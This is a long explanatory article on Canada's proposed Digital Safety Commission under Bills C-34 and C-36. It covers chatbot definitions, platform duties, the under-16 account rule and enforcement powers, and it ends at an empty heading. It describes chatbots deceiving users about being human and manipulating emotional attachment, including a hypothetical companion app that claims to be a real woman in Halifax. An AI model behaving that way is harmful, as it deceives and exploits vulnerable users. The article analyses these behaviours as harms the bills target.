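# Canada's promised digital regulator "with teeth": the Digital Safety Commission and the minister's pledges of September 2026

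## The promise of September 2026 and what it refers to

The Digital Safety Commission of Canada is a proposed federal regulator for social media services, AI chatbots and the handling of personal data by businesses. Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, and Bill C-36, a privacy bill, would create it and set its powers. The government introduced both bills in June 2026. Reporters call the commission the "super-regulator" because it would combine work that other countries tend to give to separate bodies. It does not yet have any members, staff or powers.

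The Commission returned to the news on 16 September 2026, when Evan Solomon, the minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation, spoke at ALL IN, Canada's largest AI conference, in Montréal. McLauchlan (2026), in *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"*, quoted him as saying that the government was setting up "a regulator with teeth" for the first time in Canadian history. He said it would do more than "name and shame" and could hold big technology companies to account "with billions of dollars in fines" if they were abusive. He also said the government would reveal "early this fall" who would build a public AI supercomputer.

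### The rest of the speech

Most of what Solomon said that morning concerned industry. Fortin (2026), in *ALL IN 2026*, a French-language report of the speech, described three priorities: trust, economic opportunity and sovereignty. Sovereignty got the most attention. Solomon argued that unless Canada builds computing capacity at home and writes its own rules, it will have to buy capacity from someone else and follow another country's rules. He said sovereignty did not mean isolation, and spoke of partnerships with countries that share Canada's values. He put the federal fund that helps companies pay for computing capacity at $700 million. He also promised that households would not pay more for electricity to finance "someone else's innovation", a reference to voluntary data centre principles that Ottawa had published on 3 September. McLauchlan reported that Solomon pointed to the provinces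 for binding rules on data centres, since provincial regulators can write rules with "more legislative teeth".

The setting affected how people heard him. The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) describes the days beforehand. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower AI development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Be Giant's *How leaders of Canadian-made AI are working to dampen fears* reports that vandals smashed windows at Mila, the Montréal AI research centre, on the eve of the conference, and that protesters stood outside the hall on the day.

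Solomon did not directly answer when asked at the conference whether AI poses an existential risk. "We take all the risks seriously," he said, pointing to the $50 million for Canada's AI Safety Institute in the national AI strategy. He also announced up to $300 million from Canada and Germany for LawZero, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design.

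The government's promise of a regulator "with teeth" was already three months old, though that week it was easy to mistake for a response to the alarm about advanced AI. Both bills had been before Parliament since June, and they deal with harmful content, how chatbots treat their users, and personal data.

### Two bills and two ministers

McLauchlan's article presents the Commission as something Solomon proposed in his update of privacy law. This common shorthand credits the wrong minister. Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), the official record of Bill C-34, lists Marc Miller, the minister of Canadian identity and culture, as the sponsor. Miller introduced the bill on 10 June. According to a briefing note from his department, Canadian Heritage's *Question Period Note* (2026), the bill has two parts. The Digital Safety Act sets duties for social media and chatbot services,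 and the Digital Safety Commission of Canada Act creates the regulator. In the Government of Canada's (2026) news release of 10 June, Solomon appears further down, among the ministers and doctors who welcomed the bill.

Solomon's own bill came five days later. Bill C-36 would replace the privacy rules of the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), the current federal privacy law for businesses. It would also have the Commission enforce the new rules and, as DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* notes, rename it the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada. The law firm Gowling WLG simplifies this at the start of a bulletin, where it credits Bill C-36 with creating the Commission, but further down it traces the Commission to a section of Bill C-34.

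Much of what Solomon promised in Montréal depends on his colleague Miller's Bill C-34. DLA Piper points out that Solomon's own bill, C-36, cannot take effect until C-34 has passed and come into force. If C-34 stalls, C-36 has no regulator to enlarge. If C-34 passes alone, Canada gets a Commission that can fine social media and chatbot companies, but privacy enforcement stays as it is.

### How a bill becomes a working law

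Most federal bills start in the House of Commons. First reading only introduces the text. At second reading, members debate and vote on the bill's principle. A committee then hears witnesses and examines the bill clause by clause, and the House considers the committee's changes at report stage. If the bill passes a vote at third reading, it goes to the Senate, which follows much the same steps. Royal assent, given in the name of the Crown, turns the bill into an act.

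When Solomon spoke, both bills had passed only first reading. The Commons had risen for the summer on 18 June, according to Gowling WLG, and was not due back until 21 September.

Parliament often lets cabinet choose when a law takes effect after royal assent, and cabinet can start different parts on different days. A new regulator also needs members, staff and procedures before it can open a case. Officials told reporters in June that the Commission could take up to 18 months to set up after royal assent, according to BetaKit's *With update to Canada's privacy laws, feds are building a "super-regulator"*. PIPEDA would stay in force in the meantime.

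Regulations are rules that cabinet, acting formally as the Governor in Council, makes under a power that an act gives it. They bind companies just as the act does, but Parliament does not vote on them one by one. Bill C-34 relies heavily on them, including for its best-known measure, the bar on social media accounts for children under 16. On the day the bill appeared, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, observed in *Everything All At Once* (2026) that the bill sets the age but applies the rule only to services that cabinet names in regulations, and gives no criteria for choosing them. A day later, in *The Law to Be Named Later* (2026), Geist counted 50 key decisions that the bill leaves to cabinet or to the Commission. Geist opposes the age limit, so he is not a neutral reader, though he calls the bill's core duties on platforms a good starting point. His complaint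 about the missing detail holds whatever one thinks of the age limit, because members of Parliament will vote on a framework and much of what companies must do will be decided afterwards.

In these bills, the word "fines" covers both administrative penalties and fines for offences. The regulator imposes an administrative penalty itself after finding that a company broke the rules, without a prosecutor, criminal trial or conviction. For an offence, a prosecutor has to prove the case in court, and the maximum fine is higher. Fasken's *Government of Canada introduces the Safe Social Media Act* (2026) gives examples of offences under Bill C-34: disobeying an order of the Commission, breaking an undertaking, obstructing an inspector, and making false or misleading statements. All of these involve defying or misleading the regulator, and the bill rules out prison as a punishment.

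Solomon's "billions" come from how the bills cap fines. The maximum administrative penalty is $10 million or 3% of a company's gross global revenue, whichever is greater, so only a company with more than about $33 billion in annual revenue could be fined $1 billion. Some companies are that large, but most of those the bills would cover are not.

### Why "teeth" is the issue

Canada already has a privacy regulator, the Privacy Commissioner, who oversees how businesses handle personal data under PIPEDA. The Commissioner, currently Philippe Dufresne, is an officer of Parliament confirmed by both houses. The Commissioner can investigate a complaint and recommend changes but cannot issue a binding order or impose a financial penalty, as MLT Aikins' *Implications of Canada's proposed privacy overhaul Bill C-36 for organizations* explains. Blakes' *Third Time's the Charm* compares the role to that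 of an ombudsman.

A company that disagrees with the findings can decline to act on them. The Commissioner can publish the findings, which Solomon called "name and shame" in his speech, but forcing a change requires going to the Federal Court and arguing the case again. Publicity may be enough to sway a company with a reputation to protect, but a company that expects to gain more from the practice than it loses in bad press has little reason to stop.

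BetaKit reported that Dufresne has complained about this for some time and has argued for order-making powers before members of Parliament. When Solomon introduced Bill C-36, Dufresne called it "a pivotal step" and welcomed its inclusion of recommendations he had made (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026). However, the new powers would go to the Commission, and his office would keep only its oversight of government.

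The gap is wider for online safety than for privacy. The government acknowledges in its release that very little in current law requires online services to prevent harm before it happens. The Privacy Commissioner at least has a law to apply and can publish findings, whereas a federal regulator for social media and chatbots would start from almost nothing.

"For the first time in Canadian history" is easier to defend as a claim about the regulator's breadth. Geist, quoted by BetaKit, said that Canada had "no precedent" for a digital super-regulator of this kind. He did not mean this as praise, and noted that other countries tend to set up an independent body for data protection alone.

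### Earlier attempts

Solomon and Miller are each making a third attempt. The table lists the earlier attempts in order. The dates for the privacy bills come from Gowling WLG, and the online harms entries draw on accounts by Canadian Heritage and Geist. Bill numbers restart with each session of Parliament, so the newest bills do not have the highest numbers.

| Start | Proposal | What became of it |
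|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Bill C-11, a new privacy law for businesses | Died in August 2021, when Parliament dissolved for an election |
| 2021 | Public consultation on online harms | Led to no bill until 2024 |
| June 2022 | Bill C-27, a new privacy law, a tribunal to impose penalties, and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Died on 6 January 2025, when the government prorogued Parliament |
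| February 2024 | Bill C-63, the Online Harms Act, with an earlier version of the Commission | Died in the same prorogation |

Prorogation ends a session of Parliament, and unfinished government bills normally end with it. C-27 and C-63 both died this way, but only after long delays. C-27 had been before Parliament for two and a half years. Geist blames the delay to C-63 on its combination of widely supported duties for platforms with contentious changes to the Criminal Code and human rights law. The fight over speech held up the rest of the bill, and the government agreed to split it too late to save it. Miller has dropped the contentious parts but added the age limit, age checks for pornography and the rules for chatbots, which Geist expects to cause long delays of their own. Miller's bill also halves the top administrative penalty, from 6% of global revenue in C-63 to 3%, despite the promise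 of a regulator "with teeth".

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, the largest piece of AI regulation Ottawa has put before Parliament, has no successor in either bill. It would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems and required risk assessments, record-keeping and published descriptions of the systems. According to the law firm Torkin Manes, it would also have required notification when a system was likely to cause material harm. Some in industry thought it potentially stricter than the European Union's AI Act. DLA Piper says the government now prefers to deal with AI step by step, through privacy law, online safety law and rules for particular sectors.

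### How to judge the promise

The supercomputer pledge is simple to check, since it came with a deadline. The regulator is harder, because a speech can treat as settled what the bills leave open. Five questions get at most of it:

1. Which companies would the Commission cover? Solomon spoke of "big tech companies", but the user numbers that bring a service under Bill C-34 will be in regulations that cabinet has yet to make.
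2. What could it do to them, and in what order? A maximum fine says little about how a case would begin, how a company could contest it, or how large a typical penalty would be.
3. Who would control it? Cabinet would appoint its five full-time members as well as write many of the rules they enforce.
4. When could it first fine anyone? The answer depends on two bills, their starting dates, the regulations and the time it takes to build an institution.
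5. What would it leave out? The warnings that filled the news that week were about how companies develop their most advanced models, and a regulator can be strict with chatbots and careless handlers of data without having any say over that.

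## Which services would be regulated and what they would have to do

Bill C-34 regulates individual services rather than companies, so Solomon's phrase "big tech companies" does not match any category in it. For example, Google's YouTube could be a regulated social media service and its Gemini a regulated chatbot service, while its search engine could be neither. Members of Parliament are still working from the 10 June text, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026). The House debated the bill in October and sent it to the heritage committee, which began hearing witnesses in mid-November and had made no amendments by 5 December. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that the committee had one day of testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year.

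### Three kinds of service and two ways in

| Kind of service | What it is | When cabinet can designate a small one | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media service | A website or app whose primary purpose is to let users communicate by sharing content, including live streaming and pornography-sharing sites | Significant risk that harmful content is accessible on it | Reduce harmful content, take down two kinds of it, protect children, file a digital safety plan |
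| Chatbot service | A conversational AI system that meets a five-part definition | Significant risk of harm to individuals in Canada | Reduce harmful content and behaviour, intervene in crises, protect children, file a digital safety plan |
| Other online service | Any other interactive website or app in a category that cabinet has established | Significant risk of harm to children in Canada | Protect children, file a digital safety plan |

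A service on this list becomes regulated if it meets a user threshold, which cabinet has yet to set, or if cabinet designates it by regulation because of the risk it poses. Designation would let cabinet regulate a small forum full of violent propaganda, or a companion app with few but vulnerable users.

Cabinet can set different user thresholds for different types of service. It also decides how to count users. A site that people read without logging in, or a chatbot built into someone else's app, could look large or small depending on the method. Until cabinet sets a threshold or designates a service, nobody has any duties as an operator, even if the act is in force. Until then, the Commission could ask only for information about user numbers, which section 9 requires even from services below the threshold.

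Cabinet can create a category for another type of online service only after the minister directs the Commission to study it and the Commission reports that it poses a significant risk of harm to children. The Commission cannot recommend a category without the minister's direction.

Gaming platforms, for example, are outside the bill at the start, but cabinet could add them later as a category of online service, with the lighter duties in the last row of the table. Collins (2026), in *Miller considering amending C-34 to include video game platforms*, recalls that Miller left them out on purpose in June because they are not expressly social media and because covering them would intrude on private messaging. OpenMedia, a digital rights group, warned in *The Safe Social Media Act needs major fixes* (2026) that the bill could reach gaming, cloud storage and message boards. On 1 December Miller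 said he was considering an amendment to cover gaming platforms directly. MediaPolicy.ca gives Roblox as the sort of platform he has in mind.

### What the bill leaves out

A service that only lets people write to recipients they have chosen is not a social media service, which should keep ordinary messaging apps outside the law. Section 11 also exempts private messaging features on regulated social media services from the duties. The test is whether a user can reach "a potentially unlimited number of users" they did not choose. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* acknowledges that harm also happens in private messages, but argues that the law should focus on places where content spreads publicly and quickly.

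The exemption does not mention chatbots, although almost every conversation with one is private. The omission looks deliberate. In March, before Bill C-34 appeared, Geist (2026) explained that the earlier Online Harms Act could not simply be extended to products like ChatGPT, because only the user and the company see the exchange, which leaves no audience to protect, and because the old bill excluded private messaging. Bill C-34 avoids this problem by covering chatbots in a separate division.

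The bill also excludes websites whose primary purpose is selling or advertising goods and services, and those that provide search results, directories, maps or navigation. This exclusion only limits the definition of "online service", so a chatbot is not exempt from the bill just because it is on a shop's website or beside a page of search results.

The bill places no duties on internet providers for supplying basic connectivity. It also does not require any operator to search its service proactively for harmful content, though regulations can require technology that stops people from uploading child sexual abuse material.

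### What counts as a chatbot

An AI system is a chatbot service only if it meets all five parts of the definition. No regulator or court has interpreted the definition yet, so the table applies its plain wording to four products. The general assistant is something like ChatGPT or Claude. Developers reach the coding agent through a programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model without a chat window.

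| Part of the definition | General assistant | Companion app | Shop's help bot | Coding agent through an API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Communicates over the internet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (b) Available on a website or app open to the public in Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| (c) Holds a conversation in natural language, with adaptive, human-like replies | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it runs on a language model | Partly |
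| (d) Can be used to simulate a sustained human-like relationship | Very likely | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| (e) Produces replies that the developer or operator has not fully scripted | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it runs on a language model | Yes |
| Likely result | Covered | Covered | Uncertain | Probably not covered |

Part (d) largely determines which systems are covered. It depends on what a system "is capable of being used" for, regardless of what the company built it for. A general assistant sold as a tool for work and study meets this test because people also confide in it over weeks. The bill gives friendship, intimacy and therapeutic support as examples. The repeated contact can happen over "multiple interactions or sessions", so a system may not need to remember a user from one day to the next.

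The shop's help bot is the hardest of the four to classify. An older bot with a menu and fixed answers does not meet parts (c) and (e). Many newer ones run on the same models as the general assistants, with instructions to stick to orders and returns. Nearly all of these qualify if "capable" refers to the underlying model. If the word refers to the product as the shop has set it up, a bot that keeps to those instructions probably does not qualify. The bill is unclear on which reading applies. Regulations can exclude AI systems that exclusively serve a listed purpose. There is no list yet, but customer service would be an obvious purpose to include.

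The first doubt about whether the coding agent is covered concerns part (b), because an API is not a website and it is a stretch to call it an application open to the public. That could change if the same company offers the agent in a public app with a chat panel, which would look much more like a general assistant. It could also change if a developer uses the API to build a companion app for the public. That app would be a chatbot service, and its "operator" would most naturally be the developer who runs it, since the bill defines the word only as whoever operates the regulated service "through any means". The company that trained the model might have no duties for that app. *Who controls the chatbot?* (Mehta, 2026) makes the same general point, that how the bill applies depends on how a company builds the service.

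Part (b) leaves another gap. In *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, the blogger arcanistzed thinks the definition probably captures ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Character.AI but may miss AI plush toys and learning robots for children, because the user talks to a device instead of a website or app. A toy with a companion app on a parent's phone might count, but one that connects to the internet by itself might not, even though a small child could become more attached to it than to anything on a screen.

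A chatbot that meets the definition would still need enough users, or a designation, before its operator had any duties.

### What a chatbot company would have to do

Sections 48 to 57 set out a chatbot company's duty to "act responsibly". The company must take adequate measures to reduce the risk that its chatbot communicates harmful content, which covers the same seven categories as for social media. It must also publish guidelines describing those measures, let users flag problems, and provide a contact person to hear their concerns. When a user flags a problem, the company only has to confirm that it received the flag, while a social media platform also has to tell the user what it did about it.

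The crisis rule in section 51 is the most exact. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm, or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation, then direct the user to a crisis service that suits the situation, is available at that moment and lets the user interact with a person. Unlike other duties in the bill, this one requires more than "adequate" measures or a reduction in risk, and it makes no allowance for false alarms. A novelist who asks for help with a character's suicide note is not obviously expressing an intention to self-harm, but software has to distinguish that request from a real crisis, and a cautious company would interrupt the conversation in both cases.

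Section 53 deals with how the chatbot behaves. The company has to reduce the risk that it will:

- pose as a human being in a way that is likely to fool the user, or otherwise deceive the user about being an AI system;
- pose as a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional and give advice on that basis that a user could reasonably be expected to rely on;
- use manipulative techniques to build or maintain emotional attachment in a way that may encourage the user to withdraw socially or lose touch with reality;
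- encourage self-harm, suicide, or acts that could kill or seriously injure someone.

Regulations can add to the list. Each item is narrower than press summaries tend to suggest. A chatbot can give medical information as long as it does not pretend to be a doctor. A companion app can be affectionate, and its users can grow attached to it. The third item applies only if the product uses manipulation and the attachment is of a kind that may isolate the user. That will be difficult to establish from a single conversation. As arcanistzed notes, a company may have to assess the user's relationship with the chatbot across many threads, which is hard to reconcile with the privacy of those threads.

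### "Adequate" means less for chatbots

Social media and chatbot companies must both take "adequate" measures against harmful content, but only the social media rule sets out how to judge whether they are adequate. Under section 32, the Commission must consider how effective the measures are, how large the service is, what the operator can manage technically and financially, and whether the measures discriminate. The duty does not require measures that unreasonably or disproportionately limit users' expression. Section 49, the equivalent for chatbots, is a single sentence that lists no factors and has no safeguard for expression, and section 53 also lacks both.

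A small forum could therefore cite the act to argue that it lacks the money or engineers to do what the Commission wants, but a small chatbot company could not. The company could still plead due diligence if the Commission tried to penalise it. This difference matters because many small chatbot companies rent their model from someone else. They can change the model's instructions and add filters, but they cannot retrain it, and arcanistzed argues that retraining is the more reliable way to stop a model from claiming to be human.

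The act does not require social media services to do anything that unreasonably or disproportionately limits expression, but for chatbots this safeguard appears only in the rule on age checks for pornography. This contradicts the government's own summary, which describes the safeguard as applying to regulated services generally. Chatbot companies would still have some protection, because the Commission would have to take freedom of expression into account when it writes regulations and guidelines. But they would have less than social media companies, and the act's definitions already fit chatbots badly. Several kinds of harmful content depend on "the context in which it is communicated", and hateful content has to be likely to foment detestation or vilification. Those words suit a post with an audience, but it is much less clear what they mean when a history student asks a chatbot to reproduce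 a wartime propaganda leaflet.

The gap could be a drafting oversight. Copying the factors from section 32 would easily fix it, but Miller has not publicly indicated that he plans to do so.

### Digital safety plans

Every regulated service has to file a digital safety plan with the Commission. A chatbot's plan must include the company's assessment of the risks, the measures it takes to address them, how well it thinks those measures work and the indicators it uses to judge them. It must also cover the staff and other resources devoted to the measures, the number of flags from users and how the company handled them, and any criteria the company has for alerting police. A social media plan must also include the volume of harmful content on the service, including what would have been accessible without moderation.

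The most far-reaching requirement is that companies list the topics of their research into harmful content or risky design features on the service, and summarise the findings. A platform that studied how endless scrolling affects teenagers would have to report the results even if they were unfavourable.

Companies must also publish their plans, but the public version can leave out trade secrets and any commercial, scientific or technical information that the company consistently treats as confidential. Some public versions could therefore contain little detail. The Commission would see the full plan and could accredit research and educational organisations to see the inventory of data behind it. Those organisations could then ask the Commission to order access to particular data for a research project. The inventory for a chatbot excludes the content of conversations, so researchers could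 not get chat logs this way.

A plan reports on a past period, and nothing in the sections on plans requires a company to get one approved before launching a product or continuing to run it. Much of the discussion in committee has nonetheless treated the plan as a licence. MediaPolicy.ca, for instance, describes approval of the plan as the way to get an exemption from the age limit, but section 29 provides for a separate application.

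### What a social media company would have to do

The bill lists seven kinds of harmful content. Two are sexual: intimate content that someone posts without the agreement of the person it shows, and material that sexually victimizes children or revictimizes survivors of such abuse. Two more cover the bullying of children and anything that pushes them to hurt themselves. The other three are incitement to violence, the fomenting of hatred, and terrorism or violent extremism. Sexual deepfakes count as intimate content if viewers are likely to mistake them for real recordings.

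Platforms must reduce the risk of exposure to all seven categories of harmful content, but they have to take down only content in the two sexual categories. For the other five, they can choose their own methods. The government suggests, for example, warnings or limits on sharing. Platforms must also let users block one another and flag content, and must label harmful content if they have reasonable grounds to believe that bots have made it prominent.

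MPs have fought most over the hatred category. The bill covers content that expresses "detestation or vilification" of people on grounds such as race or religion and is likely to foment it in others. Content does not qualify solely because it shows dislike, humiliates or offends. La Presse Canadienne's *Ottawa pourrait finalement modifier le projet de loi sur la sécurité numérique* (2026) reports that Conservative MP Roman Baber told Miller the definition is broader than the one in criminal law and could lead platforms to censor lawful speech. Miller replied that the bill is regulatory, not criminal. That is a fair answer about punishing users, since the bill does not punish anyone for a post, but it does not address what platforms might do to avoid fines. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) expects such broad duties to tempt platforms to over-comply. It told the committee that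 this could include quietly making lawful but controversial posts harder to find.

The safeguard in section 32 does little to prevent excessive removal, because it only says what the duty does not require and does not prohibit platforms from removing too much. National Magazine's *Digital Safety Act seen as unconstitutional unworkable* quotes a civil liberties lawyer who would have the clause prohibit unjustified limits on expression instead. OpenMedia's proposal is milder. According to Schuler, in *OpenMedia to CHPC*, the group asked MPs to require companies to assess how their safety measures affect privacy and expression, and to require the Commission to give written reasons on the same question. Either change would give the Commission a requirement to enforce against excessive removal. McGill University's Taylor Owen is less concerned, and asked the Conservatives on the committee whether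 anyone has a Charter right to receive "amplified information".

### Removal within 24 hours

Platforms must take down content in the two sexual categories before any dispute about it is settled. If a platform itself finds content that it has reasonable grounds to suspect falls into either category, it has 24 hours to block it in Canada and notify the person who posted it. The same deadline applies if a user flags the content, and the platform can dismiss the flag only if it is trivial, frivolous, vexatious, made in bad faith, or a repeat of an earlier one. Otherwise the platform must block the content, even if it suspects that the user made an honest mistake.

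The person who posted the content and the person who flagged it can then both make their case. The platform decides whether there are reasonable grounds to believe the content belongs to one of the two categories, and either person can ask it to reconsider. Someone who is still dissatisfied after these steps can complain to the Commission.

Fast removal matters to victims because a sexual image can spread widely in a day, but it also harms people whose lawful posts attract sincere but mistaken flags. How long those posts stay down will depend on regulations, because the bill only requires the platform to decide "as soon as feasible" after hearing from both sides. Regulations can also change the 24-hour limit.

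### Synthetic content and design for children

Social media platforms would have to label synthetic images, video and audio that people are likely to mistake for authentic recordings. The duty would apply only to content that meets criteria set in regulations, and only as far as labelling is reasonable. The Commission would consider whether a platform can detect such content and how often it wrongly labels real recordings as fake. The definition does not cover AI-written text. Companies that make image and video generators would not have to label content unless they also run a social media service, because the duty falls on the platforms where people see the content.

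Section 21 requires every regulated service, including chatbots, to build in design features that protect children, but the bill leaves all of them to regulations. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, asked the heritage committee to make the bill itself require safety plans to address addictive design, recommendation systems, content moderation and "interactive safeguards". Platforms would then know before the regulations arrive what the Commission will examine. The lawyer in *National Magazine* has similar features in mind, such as private settings by default, a ban on profiling children and limits on endless scrolling.

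Any regulated service with reasonable grounds to suspect that it provides access to pornography must also check users' ages to keep out people under 18. The bill defines pornography as visual, so explicit text from a companion chatbot would not trigger this requirement.

### The rule for under-16s

Section 27 would require certain social media services to prevent anyone under 16 from having an account. As Geist noted in June, it applies only to services that cabinet specifies. A 14-year-old could still watch whatever a service shows to people who have not logged in. The section does not cover chatbots. When reporters asked why, Miller called them an "evolving playing field" that researchers have studied less than social media.

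Under section 29, a platform can apply to the Commission for an exemption if it provides "adequate safeguards" for children. This exemption is central to the government's case because platforms want teenage users, and the threat of losing them should push companies to make design changes that years of requests have not produced. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* argues that voluntary action has not kept pace with the harm, and one witness told the committee that twenty years of self-regulation had failed. When he introduced the bill, Miller said, "The safety of children can't be an afterthought," according to Canadian Lawyer's *Details are vague about how Bill C-34 will ban kids*. Without such rules, parents can do little except sue after a child has been harmed.

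Government MPs have not settled on what to call the policy. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reports that in the October debate two Liberals described it as a ban, while a third, Brendan Hanley, called it an "earned exemption model".

The main objection is that a platform cannot find the 15-year-olds without checking everyone else. It can ask for identity documents, which creates a store of sensitive data that thieves could target, or it can estimate age, usually from a face scan. Geist (2026) told the committee on 1 December, in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, that a scan cannot reliably distinguish a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. He said the British regulator expects the cut-off for a further check would need to be above 18, so many young adults would have to show documents anyway. Geist (2026) has also pointed out that a site such as Reddit or X might have to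 check the same person twice, at 16 for an account and at 18 for pornography.

Commentators disagree about how intrusive the age checks would be. Geist says tens of millions of Canadians could have to prove their age. MediaPolicy.ca expects platforms to clear most adults based on their search and posting history, and to demand a document or a face scan only from people who seem close to 16. Section 27 does not rule that out, so Geist's figure probably overstates how many people would have to upload anything, though not how many the platforms would have to assess.

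Geist said that estimating age from faces is less accurate for some racialized groups, and that people without the right documents could lose access altogether. In *Mark Carney's Plan to Check Ages of Social Media Users*, LeBrun (2026) reported in November that advocacy groups feared "significant harms" to vulnerable communities and that the issue was dividing the bill's supporters.

To address privacy concerns, the bill requires the Commission to be satisfied that an age check is effective and uses personal information only to establish age, and that the company protects this information and destroys it afterwards. Companies do not have to use checks that unreasonably limit expression. These conditions are sensible and stricter than what many websites follow now. However, they do not require companies to keep Canadians' documents and face scans in Canada, and many of the firms that run these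 checks are foreign. OpenMedia, which would prefer to drop age checks entirely, told the committee that if they stay, the Privacy Commissioner should approve the methods and the law should prohibit all others.

It is unclear whether the rule would keep children off social media. Australia has had a similar ban for a year. Schuler cites studies that found 70 to 85 percent of under-16s there still on social media, and reports that once teenagers turn 16, their daily use rises above the level before the ban. Many under-16s are evidently getting around the ban, but without the share from before it, we can't tell whether it had any effect. A platform may still change its design to regain the right to enrol teenagers openly. Both Geist and MediaPolicy.ca consider Bill C-34 open to a challenge under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. France's Constitutional Council struck down the core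 of a comparable law in August 2026, partly because parents had no say. That ruling does not bind Canadian courts, but Bill C-34 gives parents no say either.

Cabinet could start the age limit before the Commission is working, which weakens the government's argument more than the Australian figures do. Only the Commission can grant exemptions or decide whether an age check is adequate, so in that case platforms would shut out teenagers and check adults with methods that no one had reviewed, and some platforms would later turn out to be exempt. The exemption would not work very well as an incentive while companies could not yet earn it. The bill lets cabinet set criteria for the exemption but does not require it to.

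Laidlaw advised the committee to delay the age limit until the Commission can examine safety plans and grant exemptions. This would keep the incentive and spare many people an unnecessary age check. OpenMedia asked for the same delay as a minimum. Geist wants to remove the ban, put safety standards in the act, and restrict younger users on platforms that fail to meet them.

Miller told reporters on 1 December that he was open to "reasonable" amendments (Karadeglija, 2026, *Government open to amending digital safety bill*). The Liberals have a majority, so he can largely decide which ones pass. According to MediaPolicy.ca, his senior officials sat beside him at the hearing, but the Conservatives did not ask them how they would avoid starting the ban before the exemptions.

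## How a case would run, from complaint to fine

Suppose a companion app tells lonely users it is a real woman living in Halifax. The app has enough users to fall under the Digital Safety Act, so its operator has a duty to reduce the risk of such deception. A father in Moncton finds the conversations on his son's phone and wants the deception stopped. Under Bill C-34, he would start by writing to the Commission.

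### Submissions and complaints

Anyone in Canada could make a submission about harmful content, a chatbot's harmful behaviour, or the steps an operator takes to meet its duties. The father could send screenshots and describe what happened. The Commission would not have to investigate, reply to him or tell the company. It could publish information about submissions only without identifying the sender or the service, so even five hundred submissions about one app would not produce a public warning about it.

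The company's employees can also make submissions, and they may know much more than a parent does. They can ask the Commission to keep their identity confidential. A member or employee of the Commission who then reveals it commits an offence and can be fined up to $5,000, or $10,000 for a repeat offence. However, if the employer works out who made the submission, the act has no rule of its own against firing them.

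Members of the public can make a formal complaint only about the two sexual categories of content, and only when that content is on a social media service. They must first make their best efforts to get the platform to remove it. The Commission must order the platform to block the content without delay, unless the complaint is trivial, made in bad faith or a repeat of an earlier one. It then hears from the complainant and the person who posted the content, and either lifts the order or makes it permanent. The bill sets no deadline for that decision.

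The complaint process only helps people who want something taken down. If a platform wrongly removes someone's lawful picture, that person cannot use the process, because a complaint must concern content that is still accessible. They can only make a submission, like the father in Moncton.

A successful complaint carries no penalty in itself. To impose one, the Commission has to open a separate proceeding over a broken duty or a disobeyed order.

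### Gathering evidence

If the Commission took up the father's submission, an inspector could begin with a written demand. Under section 80, inspectors don't need a warrant to require documents or information they consider necessary from anyone who has them. For the companion app, that could include the company's standing instructions to its model, its test results and its records of user flags.

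It could also include the conversations. When the Commission investigates a complaint about sexual content, its power to request information from the platform excludes personal information, but section 80 has no such exclusion. Inspectors can apparently get chat logs under the bill, although researchers cannot. If the company has agreed with its users to keep their chats confidential, the Commission must normally do the same, but it can disclose them if it decides that disclosure is in the public interest.

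Inspectors can make the same demands of other companies, such as the app's cloud host or the supplier of its model. A cloud host that refuses commits an offence and could be prosecuted. If the app's operator refuses, it commits only a violation, unless the refusal amounts to obstruction. The maximum penalty for that violation, however, is higher than the host's maximum fine. It is hard to see why Parliament would want to prosecute a supplier but not the company under investigation, so this may be a drafting slip.

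An inspector needs the occupant's consent or a warrant to enter a place. The bill treats remote access to a computer system as entry, so inspectors would also need consent or a warrant to log in to a company's servers. A justice of the peace can issue a warrant without hearing from the company if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the place contains something relevant and that entry is necessary. An inspector can seek a warrant just to check compliance, without suspecting a violation. Once inside, inspectors can search computers, copy files and take documents away. They can use force only if the warrant specifically allows it and a peace officer is with them.

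The Commission can summon witnesses and make them testify under oath, as a superior court can. It can accept evidence that a court would not, and it must work as informally and quickly as fairness permits. Hearings are optional. They are public by default, with many exceptions, including for trade secrets and information that could harm a company's competitive position.

These powers will work best on companies with people and records in Canada. A Canadian warrant does not authorise a search of an office in California, and a summons is difficult to enforce against an engineer who lives there. A foreign company that wants to keep doing business in Canada will probably cooperate anyway.

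### Ordering the company to change

The Commission can act before a penalty case ends. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that an operator is breaking or has broken the act, section 81 lets it order the operator to do, or stop doing, anything needed to ensure compliance. It could order the companion app's operator to stop the bot from claiming to be human and to test whether the fix works.

"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard of proof than the Commission needs for a contested penalty. The Commission could therefore make a company redesign a product on evidence that would not support a fine. The lower standard makes sense when a chatbot is endangering people, but a redesign can cost a company more than a modest penalty.

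The Commission can turn its order into a Federal Court order without arguing the case again, by filing a certified copy with the court's registrar. A company that still refuses to comply risks being found in contempt of court, which a judge can punish with a fine or jail.

The Privacy Commissioner has no comparable power. The Wire Report's *Privacy commissioner asks Federal Court to uphold recommendations in Google decision* (2026) describes an August case in which the Commissioner, who had investigated Google in 2025, had to ask the court for an order to implement his recommendations. Under Bill C-34, the regulator's decision would bind the company from the start and the company would have to go to court to overturn it, a change that could matter more than the fines in many cases.

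### From notice to penalty

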